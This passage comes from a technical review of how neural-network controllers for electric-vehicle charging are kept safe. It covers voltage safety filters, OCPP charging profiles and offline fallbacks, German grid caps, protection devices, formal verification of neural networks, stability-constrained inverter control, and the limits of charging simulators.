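Every kilowatt counts the same towards a transformer's limit. Its effect on voltage depends on where the car is. On a balanced three-phase line, a car drawing power $P_i$ at house $i$ lowers the voltage at house $b$ by roughly

$$\Delta V_b\approx\frac{R_{bi}P_i}{V}$$

where $V$ is the line's voltage and $R_{bi}$ the resistance of the stretch of wire that supplies both houses. Suppose one house on a 400-volt line is 0.1 ohms from the transformer and another is 0.3 ohms away. An 11 kW car at the far house lowers the voltage there by 8.25 volts, or 2.1%. The same car at the near house lowers the far house's voltage by only 2.75 volts, or 0.7%.

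If the far house is close to its lower limit, a kilowatt cut there helps three times as much as a kilowatt cut at the near house. Scaling all commands equally would slow the near car for little benefit. Cutting mainly at the far house is more efficient, but the people at the end of the line would charge more slowly every evening.

A voltage filter also needs the resistance of each line segment and the load at each house, and network companies' records of low-voltage streets are often incomplete. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) trains a model on measurements to predict the voltage at every bus, so it doesn't need a network map. Its safety layer then finds the smallest change to the commands that keeps the predictions within limits. Computing time is less of a problem. A controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System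 Model Predictive Control* (2026) takes about 53 milliseconds for each 15-minute step and keeps voltages about as secure as a full optimisation does.

### HetGPS: a learned limit on a physical correction

The run-time correction in HetGPS, the Australian simulation with up to 3,218 cars, uses both a physical model and a learned one. Every hour, the policy proposes a number for each car between −1 (full discharge) and 1 (full charge). The filter of Wang and colleagues then works in four steps:

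1. It predicts the voltage at each house from the last measurement and a linear model of the lines. The linear model overstates the effect of charging, so for this check the filter multiplies the effect by 0.31. If any voltage falls outside the band of 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal, the filter intervenes.
2. A neural network, trained on full power-flow calculations, estimates how far voltages will leave the band. The estimate sets the filter's "authority", the most it may change any one command, at between 0.20 and 0.35.
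3. The linear model determines which commands to change and in which direction. The program approximates the smallest sufficient change in ten rounds.
4. A last rule protects drivers. If a car would need at least 90% of its remaining time to reach its target at full power, the rule forces full charging, even if the filter has just reduced it.

Wang and colleagues call this a predictive safety filter, but it predicts only the voltages that follow the next command and computes no backup plan. Its limited authority also prevents it from pausing a car, because it can lower a command of 1 no further than 0.65.

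The table compares the policy without the filter, with a constant authority of 0.35, and with the learned authority, on the smallest and largest networks. The reward combines energy cost, battery wear and missing charge, and values closer to zero are better. A departure counts as successful if the battery is no more than ten percentage points below its target.

| Cars | Filter | Reward per car | Voltages outside the band | Successful departures |
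|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | −85.6 | 7.7% | 99.8% |
| 200 | Constant authority | −99.5 | 2.7% | 99.2% |
| 200 | Learned authority | −95.6 | 3.4% | 99.4% |
| 3,218 | None | −89.2 | 3.9% | 99.7% |
| 3,218 | Constant authority | −109.8 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 3,218 | Learned authority | −107.9 | 0.5% | 99.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the physical correction. The learned authority recovers a little reward, but on the small network it leaves more violations than the constant authority. On the large network it leaves fewer, but the constant authority's results varied so much over three training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

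Wang and colleagues also tried letting the learned model influence the direction of the correction. On the 200-car network, with the authority fixed at 0.3, the physical direction left 1.6% of voltages outside the band, and the learned direction left 7.1%. This is a reason to be cautious about filters that rely only on a learned voltage model, although the test covered just one such design. Raising the authority to 0.5 with the physical direction cut violations to 0.01%, but the reward fell to −152.

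Wang and colleagues chose simulated networks in which voltage is the binding limit. They multiplied the transformers' capacity by four and reduced the lines' resistance to 30% of the published values. The filter doesn't check thermal limits, so the 42 kW transformer would still need a headroom projection. The model also treats the three phases as balanced, which they rarely are on real streets. The study gives no guarantee for any single hour.

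The filter transfers well between similar networks. A controller trained on an eight-transformer network left only 0.75% of voltages outside the band on a 16-transformer network and 0.57% on a 32-transformer one. Each move required a new table of line resistances but no retraining.

### The TU Delft safety layer

*Can A.I. Revolutionize EV Dispatch?* (Orfanoudakis, Elders and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer developed at Delft University of Technology with GreenFlux, a Dutch charging-software company. The layer is designed to keep the grid stable, enforce power limits and preserve drivers' charging requirements. The charging policy combines the TD3 algorithm with a graph neural network, which can represent how chargers are connected and affect one another. The researchers trained and tested the system on real charging sessions and report that it coordinated large fleets while keeping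 the grid stable and sharing power fairly. Real sessions include unusual arrival times and short stays that a simulator's designer might leave out, but replaying them doesn't test late data or lost commands.

The three tasks can conflict, so any such layer needs an order of priority. In HetGPS, the rule for drivers acts last, so a car that must leave soon charges even if the voltage is already low. Headroom projection puts the transformer first and leaves the car undercharged. That order is safer for a transformer that also supplies homes, because a blown fuse cuts power to the whole street, while an undercharged car only inconveniences its driver.

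### What a filter costs

A voltage filter can hide a poor policy. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate set of HetGPS policies for a comparison without any filter. On the Australian networks, these left at most 0.06% of voltages outside the band, compared with 0.5–3.4% for the filtered set, and their rewards were within 5% of the filtered ones. They note that the two sets came from separate training runs but don't explain the gap. On this evidence, better training would have kept more voltages within the band than the filter did, with similar rewards.

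Operators can detect a policy's reliance on its filter by recording how often the filter acts and how much it changes. On one sample day with 3,218 cars, the HetGPS filter acted in 9 of 24 hours, and in the busiest of those hours it changed 98% of the commands. In that hour the filter, not the policy, was largely determining the commands. An operator who counts only overloads would see a good record until the filter's data failed and the policy had to run without it.

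A safety filter that runs during training can hide mistakes from the training algorithm. If the filter cuts requests for 15 kW and 20 kW to 11.9 kW, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the smaller request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DuMES*, argue that safety layers can therefore slow or destabilise training. Their charging controller has one layer that protects the batteries and another that delays surges in power, and its reward includes a bonus for commands that neither layer changes. Sajedi-Hosseini and Wang, with their colleagues, avoid the problem by adding the filter only after training.

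Filters can also make charging needlessly slow. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, found that a filter with fixed, hand-tuned settings often corrects too much because it isn't fitted to the controller. They train the controller and the filter's settings together. In HetGPS, the filter cut violations from 3.6% to 1.9% on a standard 33-bus test network but lowered the reward from −192 to −294.

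Margins add up when several layers each apply one. With 28 kW of household load, a 42 kW transformer has 14 kW of headroom. If the policy, the projection and a site limiter each hold back 5% of the limit they receive, the usable limit falls to 36 kW and the headroom falls by 43%, to 8 kW.

### Stale data and server failure

Control usually degrades before it fails, starting with late or wrong data. Besides the delayed readings described earlier, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues tested two faults without the projection. When the household load reading was 20% too low, the learned controller overloaded the transformer on 4.4% of days, by at most 1.7 kW. When each port had a 10% chance of appearing empty, the controller overloaded it on 13.8% of days, by up to 9.6 kW. A misread port received the plain round-robin command.

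Their projection adds up the commands for all ports, including those that appear empty, so it should still work when port data are wrong, but it can fail when a household reading is old. One remedy is to increase the assumed load as the reading ages. Suppose household load on the 42 kW site can rise by 3 kW in a quarter-hour and has never exceeded 33 kW. A reading of 28 kW then counts as 31 kW after 15 minutes and 33 kW after half an hour. With the 5% margin, headroom shrinks from 11.9 kW to 8.9 kW and then 6.9 kW, so charging slows gradually instead of stopping as soon as a reading is late.

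If the learned model crashes or produces impossible commands, a monitoring program on the same server can switch to round-robin with the headroom projection, which avoided all overload in simulation. A failure of the whole server is more dangerous because the chargers keep following the last command they received. Sending commands that expire would prevent a car told at 4 p.m. to charge at 11 kW from still doing so at the evening peak.

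### What a charger does when it loses its connection

Most public chargers communicate with their server through a standard called the Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP). Open Charge Alliance (2025), which maintains it, says that version 1.6, from 2015, is still the most widely adopted on devices with limited computing power. Smart charging is optional in that version, and it isn't part of the basic certification for version 2.0.1 either, according to Open Charge Alliance (2024). An operator therefore can't assume that a charger will store a schedule.

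Chargers that support smart charging store charging profiles, which are lists of current or power limits with start times. Version 1.6 has three kinds:

- A charge point maximum profile caps the whole charger.
- A transaction default profile applies to every new session.
- A transaction profile applies to one session and overrides the default.

Profiles of the same kind can overlap, and each has a stack level. The valid profile with the highest level applies until it expires, and then the valid profile with the next-highest level takes over. The charger then compares the session's limit with the cap for the whole charger and uses the lower.

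Enel X's *Examples for Setting Charging Profiles* includes a daily default of 15 amps from midnight, 30 from 8 p.m. and 25 from 10 p.m. It also includes a separate cap that starts at 15 amps. If both were set on the same charger, the cap would limit every session to 15 amps while it stayed at that level. The times are in Coordinated Universal Time, so in Germany in summer the 8 p.m. step would take effect at 10 p.m. local time.

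Stacking lets an operator make commands expire. The server can send each session a cautious schedule at level 0 and the learned controller's command at level 1, valid for half an hour and renewed every 15 minutes. If the renewals stop, the charger falls back to the cautious schedule without any further message.

Version 1.6 also specifies what a charger does offline. If it has a profile for the current session, it follows that profile until the session ends. Otherwise, it uses any default and maximum profiles it has stored. If it has none, it charges as though no limit applied. Twenty such chargers on the 42 kW site could draw 220 kW. Version 2.1 lets the operator set how long a profile stays valid after the connection drops. Its second edition is dated December 2025 (iTeh Standards, *Open charge point protocol 2.1 (fast track)*, 2025).

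Choosing a safe default for a crowded site is difficult. When the homes reach their highest evening load of 33 kW, the 42 kW transformer has 9 kW left. Split among twenty ports, that is 0.45 kW each, far below the 4.2 kW minimum. At most two ports can charge at once, and none can during the deepest demand-response cut. The operator could store a different daily schedule in each charger so that pairs of ports take half-hour turns. Every port would then get a turn within five hours without any communication, as long as the chargers' clocks agree.

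Often only some chargers lose their connection. The server then has to assume that those chargers draw as much as their stored profiles allow. If two offline ports may each draw the minimum, the server has to reserve 8.3 kW of a 19 kW headroom for them, which leaves 10.7 kW for the other eighteen ports.

### Restarting a charger

When a charger restarts, it first announces itself to the server, which includes the current time in its reply. If the charger can't reach the server and has no battery-backed clock, it may run its daily schedule at the wrong hour. Some chargers keep their stored profiles after a restart and others don't, so operators should test each model. If the restart ends a charging session, any profile tied to that session is lost and the default profile applies to the car.

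The order of messages also matters. If the server restores the maximum and default profiles before it allows sessions to begin, there is no period when the car charges without a limit. The randomised delay helps after a power cut, when many chargers go through these steps at once.

### Limits outside the server

A site-level current limiter measures the current in the site's supply cable and signals the chargers over a local link to draw less as the current nears its limit. It needs no internet connection, forecast or learned model. According to Open Charge Alliance (2024), OCPP 2.1 supports this arrangement with a mode in which charging follows a local energy meter. The protocol also allows an outside party to set hard limits.

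The meter has to be at the transformer, which belongs to the network company. The 42 kW transformer also supplies homes, and a meter on the car park's cable would miss their load. The limiter can also lose its link to the chargers. Many chargers then drop to a preset current, but even the 6-amp minimum on all twenty ports is too much for this transformer.

In some countries the network company can cap charging directly. Germany allows this under section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, through rules that the Federal Network Agency brought into force on 1 January 2024. The rules cover private chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW and were connected after that date. The company may reduce their power when a line or transformer is in danger of overload. In return, it can't refuse or delay the connection for lack of capacity, and the owner pays lower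 network charges. The reductions don't affect other appliances in the home.

Each device keeps at least 4.2 kW from the grid, which is almost exactly the 6-amp minimum on three phases. In two hours a car gets 8.4 kWh, enough for about 50 km. Where a home energy manager controls $n$ such devices, they share a guaranteed total that is usually

$$4.2\,\text{kW}+(n-1)\times g\times4.2\,\text{kW}$$

where $g$ is 0.8 for two devices and falls as their number grows. A charger and a small heat pump together keep 7.56 kW, and power from the owner's solar panels comes on top.

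The guarantee also limits how much protection the cap provides. On a street with thirty 11 kW chargers in use, the cap cuts the load from 330 to 126 kW. If the transformer has room for only 100 kW, the network company can't cut the load further, but a controller that rotates charging could. The rule doesn't cover public chargers, including those on the 42 kW site.

The cap normally arrives through a control box at the customer's meter and may bypass the charge point operator's server. The server would then measure cars drawing less power than it commanded and might misclassify them as nearly full, so it needs to receive the cap as well. EEBUS, one of the communication standards that can deliver the cap, handles lost connections more cautiously than OCPP 1.6. If the regular heartbeat message doesn't arrive for two minutes, the charger drops to a preset limit.

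### Fuses and relays

Fuses and protection relays are the last barrier, and they mostly respond to short circuits and severe overloads. A full load of 42 kW is about 61 amps on a 400-volt three-phase line. A standard 63-amp fuse must carry 79 amps, or 55 kW, for an hour without blowing, and must blow within an hour at 101 amps, or 70 kW. The worst overload under round-robin at the site was 61 kW, between those limits, so the fuse might or might not have blown. A load of 50 kW every evening would never blow the fuse but would slowly age the transformer.

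Medium-voltage lines usually have relays, which measure the current and open a circuit breaker. A common setting makes the delay in seconds

$$t=T\,\frac{0.14}{(I/I_s)^{0.02}-1}$$

where $I$ is the current, $I_s$ the threshold and $T$ a multiplier chosen by the engineer. With $T=0.5$, the relay trips after 19 seconds at 1.2 times the threshold and after 5 seconds at twice the threshold. Engineers set the threshold above the highest load they expect, so a moderate overload from charging doesn't trip the relay. Neither device reacts to low voltage at the end of a street. For that problem, the safety layer and the network company's cap may be the only barriers.

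### Handing control back

Lifting a charging limit can cause a higher peak than the one the limit prevented. Suppose ten cars plug in on a street at the start of every hour from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m., and each needs 11 kWh. Without any control, each group finishes in an hour and the load is a steady 110 kW. A German-style cap of 4.2 kW per car from 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. keeps the load at or below 126 kW, but at that rate a car needs more than two and a half hours to charge. When the cap ends, the cars from 6 and 7 p.m. are still charging and the 8 p.m. group has just arrived. All thirty then charge at full power and draw 330 kW, three times the load without the cap. The surge lasts 14 minutes, and the load takes another 23 minutes to return to 110 kW.

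A random delay of ten minutes would only soften the start of this surge. Limiting the cars' combined power to 126 kW until the backlog clears would work better, and all thirty would finish in about 100 minutes.

If the server switches from the fallback back to the learned controller as soon as one good reading arrives, an unreliable connection will make the site alternate between the two, and each switch changes the load. Requiring, say, half an hour of good data first prevents this. During that time, the learned controller can run in shadow mode so that the operator can compare its commands with the fallback's.

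The switch can also be gradual. On the 42 kW site, an operator could start by allowing the network no correction to the round-robin command, then widen the permitted correction to its full range over an hour. The headroom projection would have to stay on throughout, because a small correction can't cancel round-robin's overloads.

The controller's inputs may take longer to recover than the connection. For example, if a charger restarts mid-session, the count of energy the car has taken since it plugged in may reset to zero. A nearly full car will then look like a new arrival until the charger uploads its stored meter readings.

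## What can be proved about a neural controller before it runs?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove things about it before it controls a single charger. A test tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated range, including combinations that nobody thought to simulate. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, write the question as

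$$\gamma=\min_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\;m(\mathrm{NN}(x))$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the range of inputs and $m$ the margin that the network's output leaves before a limit. If $\gamma$ is zero or more, the network respects the limit everywhere in the range. If it is negative, at least one input leads to a violation.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network sets the total charging power $u$ on the 42 kW site from one input, the household load $x$ in kW:

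$$u=30-\max(0,\,x-10)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,x-30)$$

Each maximum is a ReLU, a common neural network component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The engineer wants to know whether the total load $x+u$ stays within 42 kW for every household load from 8 kW (a quiet night) to 33 kW (the highest evening load).

Interval arithmetic, the quickest method, works out the range of each term separately. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 23 and the second between 0 and 3, so $u$ is at most $30-0+1.5=31.5$ kW and the total is at most $33+31.5=64.5$ kW. This bound is correct but useless because it assumes that the household load is 33 kW and the first ReLU is zero at the same time, and the first ReLU is zero only when the load is 10 kW or less.

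A mixed-integer program keeps the terms linked by giving each ReLU a switch $b$ that is either 0 or 1. For the first ReLU, with input $z=x-10$ and output $h$, the conditions are

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le 23\,b,\qquad h\le z+2(1-b)$$

If $b=0$, these force $h$ to be 0, and if $b=1$, they force it to equal $z$. The numbers 23 and 2 come from the interval bounds on $z$. The solver then looks for the highest total over all settings of the switches:

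| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Household load (kW) | Total load (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 8–10 | $x+30$, at most 40 |
| On | Off | 10–30 | 40 |
| On | On | 30–33 | $40+\frac12(x-30)$, at most 41.5 |

The worst case is 41.5 kW, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 kW and the limit holds throughout the range.

With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ switch settings, and even a good solver slows down quickly as $n$ grows. Newer verifiers replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In this example, the first ReLU is never less than $x-10$, and the second never more than $0.12(x-8)$, so the total is at most $40+0.06(x-8)$, which again peaks at 41.5 kW. In a large network the gaps between lines and ReLUs add up and the bound becomes loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once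 on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes how it returns "true", "false" or "unknown" within a set time, where "unknown" is not evidence that the property holds or fails.

### From 150 neurons to a 793-bus grid

Power-system researchers first used these methods at the Technical University of Denmark. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) verified networks that classify a grid's condition as safe or unsafe, on grids of up to 162 buses. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) examined networks that choose generator outputs. Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting demand as cheaply as possible within the limits of lines and generators, and a trained network can approximate the answer far faster than a solver.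 The study used the simplified "DC" version of the problem, in which all the grid equations are linear.

The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 80% of the weights set to zero to make the proofs easier, and the grids had up to 300 buses. Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, but the mixed-integer program found an input that caused an overload of 511 MW, almost 33 times as much. Across all the grids, the true worst violation was on average 6.7 times the worst found by sampling. On the 57-bus grid, the program proved that no input in the range could overload a line. The proofs took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

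The worst inputs were at the edge of the range, as in the two-neuron example. Venzke and colleagues therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of inputs than it will receive in use. On three grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of the verified range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its size.

This was possible because the equations were linear. The actual AC power flow equations multiply voltages by currents, which makes the optimization problem much harder to solve. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt that could not determine the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours.

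Progress since then has come from better training and faster verifiers. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, reduced worst-case violations by including the grid's physics in training. Chevalier and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN to grid problems and in some cases made verification over 100 times faster than with Gurobi, a commercial solver. They used the identity $\min(a,b)=a-\max(0,a-b)$ to add network layers that find the smallest margin among many limits, so one verification run checks them all.

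The largest AC study here is *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025), which tests neural networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Training penalises the worst violation that linear bounds allow anywhere in the input range. For networks that predict the voltage at every bus, this removed all line overloads on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, it cut the proven upper bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 times nominal voltage. The 53 figure is physically absurd and probably reflects loose bounds more than the network's behaviour.

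Even a bound of 0.35 is too high for operation, since it would allow a voltage 35% of nominal outside its permitted band. The same network's worst violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. The penalty also lengthened training on the largest grid from 20 to 28 hours.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the proofs concern small changes to a given picture. The competition's power-grid benchmark likewise varies the loads around one known load profile and checks power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages. The verifier α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds in 5% of 60,000 checks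 on another set of image classifiers.

The charging policy on the 42 kW site is small by these standards, but a useful proof would have to cover the full range of all 68 inputs. A proof for the transformer limit would add little to a headroom projection, which enforces the same limit and depends on the same household reading. It would be more useful for voltage limits, which are harder to enforce at run time.

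### Guarantees built into the controller

Engineers can also restrict a network's structure so that every version of it has the desired property. Most of this work concerns voltage control by inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and some car chargers to the grid. An inverter can raise or lower the local voltage by changing its reactive power, which delivers no net energy. If it reacts too strongly, it overshoots and the voltage oscillates.

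Suppose one house's voltage is 4% too high. At each step the inverter makes a correction equal to $k$ times the deviation, and each unit of correction moves the voltage by $X=0.2$, so each step multiplies the deviation by $1-Xk$. With $k=6$ the multiplier is −0.2, so 4% becomes −0.8% and then 0.16%. With $k=12$ it is −1.4, so 4% becomes −5.6% and then 7.8%. The voltage settles only if $k$ is between 0 and $2/X$, which is 10 here.

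*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) extends this to many buses and curved responses. $X$ becomes a matrix of how strongly each inverter affects each bus. Voltages near nominal settle at nominal if every controller makes no correction at zero deviation, the slope of its response stays between 0 and a limit $k_i$, and the limits together satisfy $\mathrm{diag}(k)\prec 2X^{-1}$, the matrix version of $k<2/X$. Each controller is a network whose weights add up to the slope, so training only has to keep those sums within the limit. On a simulated 33-bus network, an ordinary neural controller caused large oscillations. The restricted one was stable, with an average penalty of 0.36 against 0.44 for the best straight-line response.

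A more general theorem comes from Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*. Their controllers may share measurements. At each step, every inverter moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from its present reactive power to a target $\phi(v)$ that a network computes from the voltages $v$. The theorem has two conditions. First, the targets must be monotonically decreasing, meaning that for any two sets of voltages

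$$(\phi(v)-\phi(v'))^{\top}(v-v')\le 0$$

If each inverter uses only its own voltage, this just means that its target never rises as the voltage rises. Second, the steps must be small enough:

$$\epsilon<\min\Bigl\{1,\;\frac{2}{1+L^2\lVert X\rVert^2}\Bigr\}$$

where $L$ is the steepest response of the targets and $\lVert X\rVert$ the strongest effect of reactive power on voltage. If their product is 3, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.2. The voltages then have exactly one resting point and approach it from any starting point. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance to the resting point that shrinks at every step.

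To meet the first condition, Yuan and colleagues train a network that is convex in its inputs for any weights, and use the negative of its slope as the target. The slope of a convex function never falls as its input rises, so the target never rises.

The method was tested on a 49-bus model of the University of California, San Diego's campus grid, where 13 solar inverters control voltage. The controllers learned to imitate optimal solutions for 22 days of February 2020. The test simulated 29 February with 10% random noise and the full nonlinear grid equations. The objective is the sum of penalties for voltage deviations and power losses.

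| Controller | Voltage cost | Loss cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.061 | 0.314 | 2.376 |
| Monotone, each inverter using its own voltage | 0.615 | 0.157 | 0.772 |
| Monotone, all 13 inverters sharing voltages | 0.533 | 0.165 | 0.699 |
| Optimiser with data for the whole grid | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.456 |

Most of the improvement required no communication. Measurement errors of 1% raised the cost of the local controllers by only 0.4%. The cost of the sharing controllers was still 53% above the optimum, partly because they had no data from the other buses and partly because the monotone condition excludes some better responses. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

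The same approach has also been used for other control problems. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026), for example, includes a Lyapunov condition in the training of a frequency controller.

The theorem guarantees that voltages settle, but not that they settle within the permitted band, because an inverter may run out of reactive power first. It also assumes that active power, including charging, is constant, so it does not cover controllers that vary the charging rate. The algebra seems to carry over to chargers that draw less as their voltage falls, with line resistance in place of $X$, but Yuan and colleagues leave the control of active power to future work.

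### What the proofs leave out

**Inputs outside the range.** The two-neuron network reaches the limit at a household load of 34 kW, and at 36 kW the total is 43 kW. If demand response cuts the limit to 30 kW, the network exceeds it at every load, because the limit is not among its inputs. The grid studies have a similar gap, since Venzke et al. and Giraud et al. both verified networks only for loads between 60% and 100% of the maximum. Venzke et al. left out higher loads because the optimisation then often had no solution, so their proofs do not cover the most stressed conditions.

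If the meter shows 28 kW when the homes use 31 kW, the network commands 12 kW and the total reaches 43 kW. An engineer can account for such errors in the verification by letting the true load exceed the reading by up to 3 kW. The worst-case total then rises to 44.5 kW and the proof fails, so the engineer learns of the problem before installation.

**Errors in the grid model.** Yuan and colleagues prove stability from any starting point only for a linear model of the grid. For the real equations, they prove it only for starting points near the resting point, and they have not worked out how near. Their theorem also depends on $X$, which changes when the network company reroutes power. In the example with $k=6$, a longer supply line that doubles $X$ to 0.4 changes the multiplier from −0.2 to −1.4, so the oscillations grow.

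If a neighbour at almost the same point on the feeder installs an identical inverter, each step applies two corrections and the multiplier is again −1.4, even though each inverter would pass the single-house test. The theorems avoid this by placing conditions on all the controllers together, which is hard to arrange when they come from different manufacturers.

If a delay makes each correction use the previous step's voltage, the voltage at the single house is stable only if $k$ is below $1/X$, half the earlier limit. With $k=6$, an initial deviation of 4% then grows past 10% within ten steps. Yuan and colleagues prove that small errors from noise or late messages cause only small deviations, but their result doesn't rule out this instability, because the error from the delay grows with the oscillation.

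The verification methods described here check one command at a time. Giraud and colleagues leave limits that link successive steps to future work. Li and Sun's theorem for OOD-CHARGING covers a whole day, but it bounds the average cost, not overloads.

Verifiers can have bugs. When Ladner and colleagues score verifiers, they deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include some benchmarks with known answers to expose mistakes. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds its numbers. Rounding normally changes a charger's command by a negligible amount, so a small margin covers it.

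A proof about a trained network applies to one set of weights, so any update requires a new proof. Guarantees built into a controller can survive retraining, at least partly. Cui and colleagues' slope limits hold after any retraining that keeps the same structure, as long as $X$ is still correct. Yuan and colleagues' targets stay monotone, but retraining can make them steeper, so the operator has to recalculate the largest safe $\epsilon$ before installing the update.

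## How are controllers tested before deployment, and what have field trials shown?

A proof covers a neural network's formula, but a charging command also depends on meters, a server, a mobile link, the charger, the car and the driver. Engineers test this chain for errors, usually starting with everything simulated and swapping in real parts step by step, so that the worst mistakes happen where they do no damage.

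| Stage | Real parts | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | Overloads in conditions the designer thought of | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Replay | Recorded arrivals, stays and energy | Trouble with odd sessions and wrong driver entries | Drivers' reactions to the new controller |
| Power-flow co-simulation | The network's layout, sometimes metered load | Low voltage, overloaded cables and phases | Errors in the network map |
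| Hardware in the loop | Chargers and often cars, on a simulated or laboratory grid | Delays, rounding, lost messages | Rare weather, many sites at once |
| Shadow mode | Live data from the site | Late data, habits unlike the training data | What the commands would have led to |
| Capped pilot | Everything, at a few sites with limited power | Drivers' reactions, wiring faults | Rare evenings, effects of scale |
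| Wider release | Everything | Synchronised charging, faults in one charger model | Conditions that have not occurred yet |

Nearly all the learned charging controllers described so far have stopped at one of the first three stages.

### What the simulators leave out

EV2Gym, the simulator that Ou and colleagues used, draws arrival times and lengths of stay from Dutch charging statistics and gives each car the charging limits of a model sold in the Netherlands. It represents each transformer as a power limit in kilowatts (Orfanoudakis, Diaz-Londono and colleagues, *EV2Gym*, 2024). It doesn't calculate voltages, so it can't show when the voltage is low at the end of a long street.

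The errors in its load forecasts are also easier to handle than those in real ones. Each forecast is the true load plus a random error centred on zero. If the errors are independent from one quarter-hour to the next, as the description suggests, they largely cancel out, and a typical error of 3 kW per quarter-hour falls to 0.75 kW in the four-hour average. A real forecast that misses a cold evening is too low for the whole evening, so its errors don't cancel out.

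Even in this easier setting, learned controllers can perform worse than simple rules. Over 100 simulated runs with 20 chargers, a round-robin rule missed the purchased power by 57 kWh per run. The best of six off-the-shelf learning algorithms missed it by 213 kWh, and an optimiser with perfect foresight missed it by 46 kWh.

The simulator *Chargax* (2025) runs entirely on a graphics processor and is 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier simulators. It assumes a fixed voltage and a constant charging rate within each time step. Its standard inputs cover arrivals, drivers, car models and prices, but not the load of neighbouring homes. A developer would have to add that load before testing a controller for the 42 kW site.

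*ACN-Sim* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) models the Caltech chargers in more detail. It includes unbalanced phases, chargers that accept only certain currents, batteries that charge more slowly as they fill, and drivers who enter the wrong departure time. It assumes nominal voltage and cannot simulate cars discharging into the grid. SustainGym turns ACN-Sim into a standard RL benchmark, but Orfanoudakis and colleagues think it adds little to the simulation itself.

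Researchers usually test controllers for transmission grids on Grid2Op, an open-source platform from the French transmission operator RTE. The controller reroutes power by switching connections inside substations, typically in five-minute steps, and a line that stays overloaded for several steps disconnects. Grid2Op calculates a steady state for each step, so it leaves out the swings in voltage and frequency in the seconds after a fault, when emergency controls act.

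### Errors that never crash the program

A simulator can also be wrong about things it does model. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own simulator, which sends cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. The program counted each rejected car again every second instead of once, and in one configuration it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections in episodes with 75 cars.

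Another error made one term of the reward about 10,000 times too small. If that happened to an overload penalty, training would produce a policy that ignores the transformer, and the program would still run without reporting an error. A developer can catch such errors by running a simple controller and comparing its result with one worked out by hand. For example, with twenty cars charging at 11 kW and homes using 23 kW, the 42 kW site should show an overload of 201 kW.

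A third error spoiled the comparison between controllers. Researchers often give two controllers the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that both face the same simulated events. In this program, the controllers and the simulated charger breakdowns drew on a single generator, so controllers that used more random numbers faced different breakdowns. The number of cars matched in all 42 pairs of runs, but the breakdowns differed in every pair.

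Moumni and colleagues then made 56 new runs to check whether this error had changed an earlier comparison of two reward formulas, and detected no significant effect. They caution that seven seeds give the test little power, but it actually had none, because its p-value could not fall below 2/128, or 0.016, and the correction for eight comparisons required a value below about 0.006. Even the largest effect would have needed at least nine seeds to pass.

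### Replaying recorded sessions

Controllers can be tested on recorded charging sessions instead of invented driver behavior. The Caltech group has published more than 66,000 such sessions, and in a replay of one month of them, the results depended heavily on how the wiring was modeled. When ACN-Sim treated the garage as a single-phase system, rules that charge the most urgent cars first met up to 8.6% more of the demand than round-robin. With the real three-phase wiring and very little capacity, round-robin did better than the urgency rules. MPC came close to the optimum in both cases.

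A replay of recorded charging sessions can't show how drivers would have reacted to a new controller. A driver whose car charges slowly may stay longer or stop using the site. The recorded energy may also be less than the driver wanted. If the old controller delivered 8 kWh to a driver who wanted 12, and the replay treats 8 kWh as the need, a new controller that also delivers 8 kWh gets a perfect score.

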